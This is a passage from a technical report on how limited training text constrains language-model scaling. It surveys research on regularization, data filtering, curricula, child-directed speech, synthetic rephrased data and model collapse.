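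Diffusion also needs an enormous amount of compute to outperform ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute it needs to overtake even a weakly regularized ordinary model grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.17, so doubling the text multiplies the required compute by 4.5. For the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Reflection's Beam, their formula gives about 7 × 10^30 operations, more than 10,000 times the largest known training run.

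Hiding random input tokens during training can improve results even when weight decay is already strong. In Xu and colleagues' method, **masked-input regularization**, an ordinary model makes its usual predictions on each passage, then repeats them on a copy with random tokens hidden. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. An oversized network can memorize which word follows an unusual detail in a passage, such as a rare name. If those details are sometimes missing, the network has to learn patterns that also work in other passages.

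The method lowered the loss slightly at all five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and with every random start. The improvement grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The most striking benchmark result, a rise of ten percentage points in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive because accuracy started at 45%, worse than guessing.

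### Sparse models

In a sparse model, only part of the network is active at a time. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), an ICML conference paper, tests sparse models on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Repeating the data remained useful for longer in these models than in dense ones. For a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest when about half of the network was inactive. Even sparser models were better for saving compute, especially with more text. Sparse models also often gained more from longer training than from additional active parameters. These results suggest that sparsity acts partly as a regularizer, though the best level of about 50% is far below the sparsity of recent mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3.

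### A floor without a maximum size

At the scales tested, larger models stopped improving because regularization was too weak, not because the text set a fixed limit on useful size. Xu and colleagues extended Kim and colleagues' finding to a higher ratio of parameters to tokens by training strongly regularized models on 100 million unique tokens. Loss fell from 3.42 at 257 million parameters to 3.35 at 1.4 billion, or 14 parameters per unique token.

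A loss floor remains, however. Xu and colleagues tuned the training for 20 combinations of model size and unique text, and described the results with a formula they call SoftQ:

$$L = E + x^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad x = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

As N grows, the term with A vanishes, and the loss approaches a floor that depends only on the amount of unique text, U. The constant ρ controls how sharply the limiting factor shifts from model size to text. The formula's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and it also fits Kim and colleagues' results much better. In the experiments, more text lowered the loss more for larger models. The older formula doesn't capture this because it adds separate terms for size and data, which implies that more text lowers the loss equally for small and large models.

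Near the floor, adding text lowers the loss far more than adding parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that, for a single model with tuned weight decay, doubling the text from 200 to 400 million tokens would lower the floor by about 0.22, while making the 1.4-billion-parameter model infinitely large would lower its loss by less than 0.04. Xu and colleagues' curve gives almost the same gain from doubling the text, 0.23. But with unlimited text, Kim and colleagues' curve levels off at about 1.9 and Xu and colleagues' at 0.3, so neither is a reliable guide to trillions of tokens.

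Better methods also reduce the lowest loss a model can reach with a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues found that, for every amount they tried from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, standard training would need more than five times as much text to match the combined recipe. Their fitted curves suggest that this ratio would stay about the same with more text. If it held for the largest models, using the recipe would be equivalent to having five times as much text. That would be valuable, but if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would grow fivefold in less than two years anyway.

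These experiments are all much smaller than frontier training runs. Beam's unique text is more than 8,000 times as large as the largest collection Kim and colleagues used, and 137,000 times as large as the Slowrun's. On that largest collection, which had 1.6 billion tokens, their largest model had less than one parameter per unique token, so the evidence that very high ratios of parameters to tokens do no harm comes only from the smaller collections. A model with seven parameters per token of Beam's text would have 96 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take about 6 × 10^28 operations, more than 100 times as many as the largest known run.

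## Better-chosen and better-ordered data

So far, this report has treated every token the same, whether it came from a physics textbook or a page of spam. If a model learns far more from some text than from other text, a developer who is short of data could make up for it by choosing better text. But filtering also removes unique tokens that a large network might have learned from.

### How filters work

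Most pipelines start with crude rules. Mohri and colleagues describe several that helped produce DCLM-Baseline, the 3.8-trillion-token filtered version of DCLM-Pool. One drops pages that a language detector doesn't classify as English. Another drops pages in which too many lines or phrases repeat. A third keeps a page only if common words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur in it at least twice, which rules out many lists of products or keywords.

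Deduplication removes copies from the training data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a common order, first discarding exact copies, which takes little compute, and then comparing short signatures of the remaining documents to find near-copies.

Finally, developers filter the pages with a classifier, a small, fast program that learns to recognize good text from examples. The examples may be texts the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, or a sample of pages that a language model has graded for educational value. The classifier then scores the whole collection, and the developers keep the pages above some threshold. The score measures how closely a page resembles the good examples, which is not quite the same as its quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) compares such scores with an artificial scale of quality, made by scrambling the words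 in a growing share of documents. Better data on the artificial scale gave larger improvements in an orderly way, but data sorted by classifier score did not follow that pattern.

For small models, good filtering can make up for having much less text. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) scored 496 million German web documents for coherence, information and educational quality. Only 5% passed all three tests, leaving 28 billion tokens. A model with 350 million parameters averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks after 3.6 passes through this text, compared with 34.4% after one pass through 100 billion randomly chosen tokens. Strict filtering did not always help, as another team's filtered collection of 21 billion tokens gave only 33.1%. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that team used for grading.

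Repetition did almost no harm in this experiment because the model was so small. Even after filtering, it had 80 unique tokens per parameter, while a model a hundred times larger would have had fewer than one with the same data.

### Better data against better models

Patel and Han's comparison of data with model design is the broadest evidence that choosing text well helps. They attributed a 12-fold gain in efficiency to data and a 3.7-fold gain to models. The yearly training recipes they compared ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo-2, an open model, in 2025. The yearly text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and calculated how much less compute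 a newer recipe or collection needed to reach an older one's score.

Switching from both the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions improved efficiency by about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give about 44-fold. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy, and Patel and Han suspect that the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their error bars.

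Patel and Han also warn that small runs understate the benefit of work on models. Many of the important changes since 2019 made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, which helps little in a run of 10^19 operations. The results also depend on the benchmarks. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because knowledge of ordinary English prose helps on the tests. Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better at larger scales because it is much bigger.

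At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations will train a model of about 290 million parameters on six billion tokens. Even OpenWebText contains more than that. These models could therefore train on only a small sample of any recent collection, and filtering improved that sample without leaving too little text to train on.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which there is enough compute to use all the text many times. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and made five filtered versions of it:

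| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to one billion parameters on each version and on the raw sample, for up to 100 billion tokens in total, and tuned the weight decay. They measured loss on three collections of fairly clean text, one of them educational and one synthetic, so the test did not favour models that had learned to predict spam.

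The raw sample gave the worst results of all with little compute, but the best with the most compute. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on the four looser filters. From 330 million parameters upwards, though, the raw sample overtook all five filtered versions if training went on long enough, and it did so sooner with larger models. The billion-parameter model trained on raw text had the lowest loss, 3.37. Because DCLM-Baseline had only 14 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens of it, more than RefinedWeb had, and the raw sample still gave better results.

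The crossing point comes later as the collection grows. For the billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three epochs on two billion and ten epochs on ten billion. For an 80-million-parameter model on ten billion tokens, raw text never overtook RefinedWeb. The crossing point therefore depends on the size of the model relative to the text. A billion-parameter model has 1.5 parameters per unique token of the 670-million-token raw sample but more than 11 per token of its RefinedWeb version, so it runs out of new material much sooner on the filtered text.

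Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of bad text, made-up words of three to eight random letters and additional web documents with their words shuffled. Small models did worse with either kind. But at 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with added shuffled documents reached a lower loss than the model trained on the raw sample alone. The exception was the model given eight times as much shuffled text as raw text, which was still improving. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words belong together. The made-up words contain nothing to learn, but they did less harm as models grew.

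A simple mathematical model suggests why size helps. Suppose the data comes from several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, and the learner is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can represent at most r independent patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of the patterns in the data, from largest to smallest, the lowest possible error is

$$\text{error} = \sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

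A learner whose r is smaller than the number of patterns has to leave some out, and junk can displace useful material. Once r is large enough to fit them all, the sum is zero and junk does no harm. Real networks are far more complicated, but the experiments show the same behaviour.

False statements are a different matter, because a model cannot set them aside as easily as gibberish. Let p be the share of relevant text that supports the right answer to a question, t the share of that text that a filter keeps, and f the share of contradicting text that it keeps. In another simplified model, filtering lowers the loss on the answer by

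$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\frac{f}{t}\right)$$

Filtering lowers the loss only if the filter keeps true statements more often than false ones, and it helps little if p is already high. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web documents against exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, so p is about 0.94 and even a perfect filter would lower the loss by less than 0.07. A filter that discards 98% of the web may also remove nearly everything on an obscure subject.

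Differences in compute explain most of the apparent conflict with Patel and Han. A developer with only enough compute to process a small part of the available text should pick the best part. A developer who can train a large model on all of it several times loses more by filtering out tokens than by keeping the junk. Patel and Han expected this. The measures also differ, which probably makes filters look better than they are in benchmark comparisons. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

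Filtering will remain worthwhile for some time. From the crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take before training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool beat training on its RefinedWeb version. They got about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the largest known training run, whether they assumed 600 tokens per parameter or four epochs. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the two assumptions describe very different models. That much compute would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 epochs under the first assumption, and one with about 170 trillion parameters under the second. Both estimates extrapolate from samples of at most ten billion tokens, in which duplicates are much rarer than in the full pool, and the experiments included no mixture-of-experts models.

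The result implies that, with enough compute, much of the text that filters now discard would become usable and would support larger models than the text that passes the filters can.

### Pruning and the hope of beating power laws

Under a power law, each halving of error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues showed mathematically that ranking examples well and discarding the right ones might make error fall exponentially with the number kept. With image classifiers, they got error to fall faster than a power law. They also found that it is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

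Language-model filters have not achieved anything like that. They seem to reduce the compute needed by some factor. In *FLUX* (2026), for instance, a three-billion-parameter model trained on text from the paper's pipeline needed about a third less compute to reach the same overall score as one trained on DCLM's text. Since raw text eventually overtakes filtered text, the advantage of current filters shrinks with scale.

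### Labelling text instead of discarding it

A developer can also keep poor text in the training data and label it as poor. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model rate each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They turned the ratings into one of five labels, from low to high, and put the label in front of the document. The model being trained learns what usually follows each label. Afterwards, a user can put the "high" label in front of a request to get text like the highest-rated documents.

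Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, with labels on only some of the mathematics and code. Its average score across benchmarks was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2%. When they kept training an existing model on mathematics and code, labels reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 2.8, even counting the compute used to produce the labels. When used without a label, the model did about as well as one trained normally, so the benefit comes from using a label to ask for the better kind of text.

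These comparisons are with unlabelled training on the same documents, so they don't show that labelling beats discarding the low-rated ones. Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known grammars and found that models trained with labels naming the grammar were sometimes worse at working it out from a short passage. Still, labelling is attractive for a large model that is short of text, because it removes no unique tokens.

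### Saving the best data for last

Developers often train on ordinary web text first and save their best data for the end. Whether this helps depends on the learning rate, which usually falls towards the end of training. Late data has less training after it to weaken its effect, but the model learns little from it if the learning rate is already low.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) separates the two effects. A model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens, a tenth of them mathematical. When the learning rate fell steadily throughout the second stage, mixing the mathematics into the web text earlier gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but with a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was better. The best results came from keeping the rate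 high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training. This held in all 19 sets of runs, including some with mixture-of-experts models.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives similar results for benchmark scores. More curated text in the last tenth of training raised scores when the learning rate had stayed high until then, and slightly lowered them when the rate had been falling gradually.

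In the German experiments, using good text throughout training also worked better than saving the best text for the end. A model that repeated the filtered core from the start averaged 39.2%. One that trained on 50 billion random tokens and then 50 billion from the core averaged 37.6%, and one that trained on coherent text in ascending order of educational quality averaged 37.2%.

### Easy text first

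**Curriculum learning** means presenting training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. If it helped models learn much more from the same text, it would loosen the limit that data places on their useful size. It might also help explain how children learn from so little, since adults talk to toddlers in short, simple sentences.

Teams in BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a child might hear, have tested the idea many times. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 of the 31 teams in the first contest tried a curriculum. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for a model to predict, and some gradually enlarged the vocabulary. Most got no consistent improvement. One team tested the main types of curriculum with careful controls, found that none helped consistently,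 and won an award for a useful negative result.

Curricula did not appear to help in the second contest either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) estimates that entries with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than otherwise similar ones, although the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Teams chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect which teams chose curricula. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach, but the best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict.

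Some ways of ordering training data do help. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by their estimated effect on the model's training and beat random order by up to 4.6 percentage points with one kind of network and 12.4 with another. The paper suggests that the gain comes from the mechanics of training, not from any likeness to child development. Order may also matter less for larger models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), training small models was less stable in random order than with a linguistic curriculum, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

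### Training on what children hear

These curricula ordered data by stand-ins for difficulty. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, instead tested the order in which children actually hear language. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 29 million words of transcribed English conversations with children, including the children's own speech. To test the effect of order, they divided the conversations into five blocks and trained on each block ten times before moving to the next.

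On a grammar test that requires choosing the correct sentence from a pair, the models scored 75.6% when the conversations ran from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Differences of this size are within the variation between runs. Changing the order of synthetic conversations written for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15 had no effect either. About 90% of the real transcripts involve children between two and five, so they were not an ideal test, but the synthetic conversations covered a much wider range of ages.

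Feng and colleagues also compared child-directed speech with equal amounts of other text, this time in ordinary training for up to 20 epochs. Word similarity is the correlation between the model's and people's judgments of which words are alike in meaning:

| Training text | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Synthetic conversations with children | 78.5% | 0.42 |
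| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Models trained on real speech to children did no better on grammar than those trained on Wikipedia, and did worst of all on meaning. The varied mixture did best. The order of utterances within a conversation had a small effect. Shuffling them lowered the grammar score by about one point and also worsened results on word similarity.

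Other comparisons have produced conflicting results on grammar. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) cites the BabyBERTa studies of 2021, which found child-directed speech better than Wikipedia for teaching linguistic structure. But in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on child-directed speech did worse than models trained on Wikipedia in most cases.

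This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because the words they hear, or the order they hear them in, are unusually instructive. If the transcripts were unusually instructive, a language model should have gained at least some benefit from them. Feng and colleagues conclude that children probably have a more efficient way of learning.

A transcript leaves out much of what suits speech to a particular child. Parents respond to what the child has just said or looked at, while a model trained on transcripts receives the same text whatever it has learned. Simple speech may also help with problems that a text model doesn't have. Haga and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, cite studies in which four-month-olds preferred child-directed speech and infants found it easier to divide into words. A model receives text already divided into tokens, and its attention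 doesn't need to be held. Order may also matter more for vision than for language. Feng and colleagues mention an experiment in which models trained on infants' visual experience did better in developmental order than in reverse.

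## Text written by models

A developer who runs out of good text can have a model write more. Models can produce trillions of tokens of this **synthetic data**, far more than anyone could pay people to write. But if a model learned only from one collection of text, it is not obvious what its writing could add to that collection.

### What a model's own text can add

Information theory gives this objection a precise form. Let W be the facts about language and the world that a new model should learn, H the human text, and S the text that a model trained only on H goes on to write. S depends on W only through H, since any random choices made in the writing have nothing to do with W. The data processing inequality then gives

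$$I(W;S) \le I(W;H), \qquad I(W;H,S) = I(W;H)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A learner that could draw every possible conclusion from H would therefore gain nothing from S.

Real networks draw far fewer conclusions. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a well-known failure in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" cannot work out that "B is A". The reversed sentence contains no new information, yet the model needs to train on it. The inequality limits the information in the text, but not how much of it a given network extracts with a given amount of training.

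Synthetic text can help when a stronger model that learned from other text writes it, because S then contains information that H lacks. This helps a developer catch up, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. A filter or automatic checker can also add information from outside. If one program in eight passes its tests, learning that a particular program passed supplies three bits of information.

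The other two ways add no information. A model can present the same facts in many forms, so that the network trained on them learns the facts rather than one wording. It can also use computation to work out what a text implies but doesn't state. In *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), for example, models take finished software projects and write out the planning and steps that might have produced them. This expands an average project from about 4,900 tokens to 12,100.

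### Rephrasing web pages

The most common method is to give a model a web page and ask it to rewrite the page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare such instructions. Pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of common questions made better training data than filtered web text or earlier kinds of synthetic text.

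Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much a model improves when a fixed amount of training text is supplemented with rephrased copies. They first trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents. With well-chosen weight decay and repetition, its loss was 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and tuned the mixture of original and rewritten text. The loss on ordinary web text fell to 3.41 and appeared to level off. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, over 18 times the original text, but they lowered the loss only as much as having 1.48 times as much human text would.

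The arrangement of the rewrites also matters. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would take about eight months to grow 1.80-fold. All three methods also lowered the estimated floor for ensembles by at least 0.12. Text that a model of the same size generated without a source page did not lower it, so rephrasing seems to add something that combining models does not.

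Some of the gain may have come from what Llama 3.1 8B had learned from its 15 trillion training tokens. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of this advantage. They trained a rewriter, the same size as the final model, for one pass on five billion tokens of educational web text. They then taught it to follow rewriting instructions using a stronger model's rewrites of only 1,000 documents. The rewriter rewrote the whole collection, and they trained a new model on a mixture of the original and rewritten text.

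At all four sizes, from 550 million to three billion parameters, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best model trained on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% with enough compute for three passes through the human text, and 71% with enough for 24. These results are good evidence that rephrasing can help without a stronger teacher, but the size of the benefit is less certain, because better regularization would probably have narrowed the gap. The three-billion-parameter model trained on human text alone began to overfit after three epochs with only 0.6 parameters per unique token, while Kim and colleagues' earlier experiments with strong weight decay reached eight epochs at seven parameters per token.

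### Textbooks written from scratch

In textbook-style generation, the developer gives a model a topic or an outline instead of an existing page, and asks for a chapter with definitions, examples and perhaps exercises. The facts come from what the model has learned. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared generated textbooks with rephrased web text by training over 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than unfiltered web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss than web text. When they made up a third of the mixture, the model overtook one trained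 only on web text after about 20 billion tokens.

The five- to tenfold speedup probably overstates what a developer who already has good text would gain. The human text in this comparison was unfiltered, so rewriting it also had the effect of filtering it. Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites of the carefully filtered DCLM collection helped less.

Kang and colleagues also varied the size of the model that rephrased the text. Rephrased text from an eight-billion-parameter model was better training data than text from a three-billion-parameter model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better and sometimes worse. If the benefit came mainly from the rephrasing model's knowledge, the largest model should have produced the best text. The result fits better with the idea that the benefit comes from presenting the same facts in another form.

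### Learning from related documents

In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues first train a model on a fixed collection of documents in the usual way. They then find pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and train the model further to write the second document when given the first. Finally, they use this model to write new documents based on those in the collection, and train another model from scratch on both the human and the synthetic text. The method uses neither instructions nor a stronger model to produce the synthetic text.

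Ordinary training mostly treats documents as unrelated, so it misses much of what they have in common. To write a plausible companion to a document, a model has to work out the underlying subject and write something else about it. For instance, a model given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a three-billion-parameter model at two scales. They compared it with a model that repeated the human text for 20 epochs and with one that had far more human text:

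| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unique human tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Average accuracy with repetition alone | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more human text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

The synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of more human text in the smaller test and 48% in the larger one. (The comparison model had 20 times as much human text in the smaller test, but only about ten times as much in the larger one, because the collection ran out.)

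These percentages come from accuracy on questions. The method looks weaker when measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and so also falls as predictions improve. On one collection of web text, synthetic documents gave 52% of the possible improvement in perplexity in the smaller test, but only 17% in the larger one. An automated check also found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

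Yang and colleagues also tried spending extra compute on a larger network rather than on synthetic text. With the same ten billion unique tokens repeated 20 times, a model with six billion parameters scored 2.7 points higher than one with three billion, slightly more than the gain from synthetic text. The smaller network, with 0.3 parameters per unique token, was therefore still below the maximum useful size, even with 20 epochs. The two approaches helped on different benchmarks, so a developer could probably benefit from combining them.

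### Training on patterns that are not language

If a model could learn useful general skills from patterns that contain no language, a simple program could supply unlimited data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 12-by-12 grid in which every cell has one of ten values. At each step, a tiny network with random parameters calculates each cell's next value from that cell and its eight neighbours. Lee and colleagues ran many grids, each with its own network, and discarded sequences that a file-compression program could shrink by half or more, because these were too simple. They divided the grids into two-by-two patches and treated each patch as a token.

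Predicting the next patch requires a model to infer the hidden rule from earlier grids. Lee and colleagues hoped this would teach models to find patterns in whatever came before. They trained a network on 164 million of these tokens, kept most of its parameters but replaced those that handle individual tokens, and then trained it on ordinary text. Compared with starting from random parameters, this lowered the final perplexity by 4% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 6% for one with three billion. It also worked better than preliminary training on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

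Most of this advantage seems to have come from a poor starting point in the comparison model. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment at 400 million parameters and found a 5.4% improvement. When they made the token parameters' random starting values smaller, the ordinary model's perplexity improved by 9.0% and the benefit of the grids disappeared.

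In further tests, the grids did help when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting values, but not when it had a billion. With a fixed compute budget, training only on text was always better than spending some of the compute on grids, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Models quickly lost the ability to predict the grids after the switch to language. Mixing the grids into the text throughout training prevented this, but did not clearly improve results on language.

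The method is therefore of little use to a developer with trillions of tokens. The benefit at 50 to 100 million tokens is more relevant to the comparison with children, who hear about that many words. It suggests that a prior with no linguistic content can reduce how much language a learner needs, though only slightly in these experiments.

### The best share of synthetic text

The right amount of synthetic text depends partly on what it costs to write. Roberts and colleagues calculate the total compute as

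$$C = 6ND + 4N_w\,s\,D$$

where N is the size of the new model, D its number of training tokens, s the share of them that are rewrites, and N_w the size of the writer. The writer uses about two operations per parameter to read each token and two to write one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter writer and rewrites making up 32% of the text, writing adds under 2% to the cost of training a model with 22 billion parameters. For a model with 100 million parameters, it would cost more than three times as much as the training itself.

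When human text was plentiful, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. Kang and colleagues also found that about 30% was best for rephrased text, though they did not count the resources used to write it. For model-written textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

Roberts and colleagues used 10^22 operations to train a 22-billion-parameter model on text that was 32% rewrites. Its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte over 16 collections of text, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on human text. It also predicted ten of the collections better than the model that wrote the rewrites did, with about a tenth of that model's training compute. A model can therefore outperform the one whose text it learns from.

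But most of the improvement came from material that the human text lacked. Computer code, one of the 16 collections, accounts for a third of the improvement, and the model that wrote the rewrites had been trained on a lot of code. Eight others, mainly Wikipedia, news, scientific papers and cleaned web pages, account for only about 4% in total. For ordinary prose, the rewrites helped about as much as the new human text they replaced.

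### Whether larger models gain more

This breakdown matters for a dispute about whether large models can keep benefiting from paraphrased text. Qin and colleagues trained models on repeated and paraphrased text and projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at around seven billion parameters. For models that start with 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that unlimited paraphrases would be worth about 18 times the original text at 50 million parameters, 0.7 times at 600 million, and only 0.03 times at seven billion. Roberts and colleagues present their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this projection. But rewrites barely improved that model's predictions of ordinary prose, so it does not show that large networks can keep learning more from rewrites of the same facts. Qin and colleagues' projection is also uncertain, because their largest model had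 only 600 million parameters.

Two other studies also seem to disagree. In Kang and colleagues' runs, larger models did best with a smaller share of synthetic text, but in Kim and colleagues' tests, a model five times larger gained more from it. This is probably because Kang and colleagues had plenty of human text, so each synthetic token replaced a new human one. Kim and colleagues had only 200 million human tokens and would otherwise have had to repeat them.

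Qin and colleagues' formula supports this explanation. The value of unlimited paraphrasing falls quickly with model size N if the amount of text grows in proportion to N, but rises slightly, as N to the power 0.22, if the amount of text is fixed. A larger network therefore need not gain less from synthetic text when human text is scarce, which is the case that matters for useful size.

Adding more synthetic text eventually stops helping, at a point that depends on the method. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of simple rephrasing levelled off at around 32 versions per document. According to Roberts and colleagues, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that the benefit of synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and at fewer tokens for larger models.

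### What developers disclose

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of synthetic training data. The data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens for this model, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, a trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The total is more than half as many tokens as the unique text in Reflection's Beam. Kim and colleagues also list the open models Kimi K2 and Olmo 3 among the releases that use synthetic data.

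Patel and Han think it is obvious that the leading labs also use synthetic data widely. They consider it crucial to know whether synthetic data can enlarge a training set without making the model worse, but they did not test this. A developer that generates a lot of synthetic text has not shown that it can, because the developer may be using the text to improve the format and quality of its data rather than to support a larger network.

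### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic text comes from a 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. Each generation tended to predict real text worse than the one before, and rare material disappeared first. The researchers called this **model collapse**.

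Rare material can be lost because a finite sample may not include it. If a word makes up one in a million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the word cannot learn it, so the word is also missing from the text it generates to train the next model.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse happens because each generation's text replaces the last, and that adding synthetic text to the real text avoids it. A simple example shows why. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average from n examples, and the examples have variance σ². Each generation then produces n new examples around its own estimate. If these replace the old ones, the errors add up, and after k generations the expected squared error is

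$$\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each generation instead adds its examples to all the earlier ones, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total, so its error counts for less:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times its original size in the first case and 1.63 times in the second. Keeping the real text prevents the error from growing without limit, but this example gives no reason to expect the synthetic text to improve anything.

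Some later work was more pessimistic. Kang and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which synthetic text did lasting harm even when it made up just 1% of the data for a small model. In Kang and colleagues' own, much larger experiments, rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, but textbook-style data showed some of the predicted harm, especially in small runs. A model that rephrases text works from a real page, which may explain why its output preserves more of the variety in human writing. From fitted curves, Kang and colleagues predict that every mixture of human and synthetic text would eventually reach a lower loss than unfiltered web text alone.

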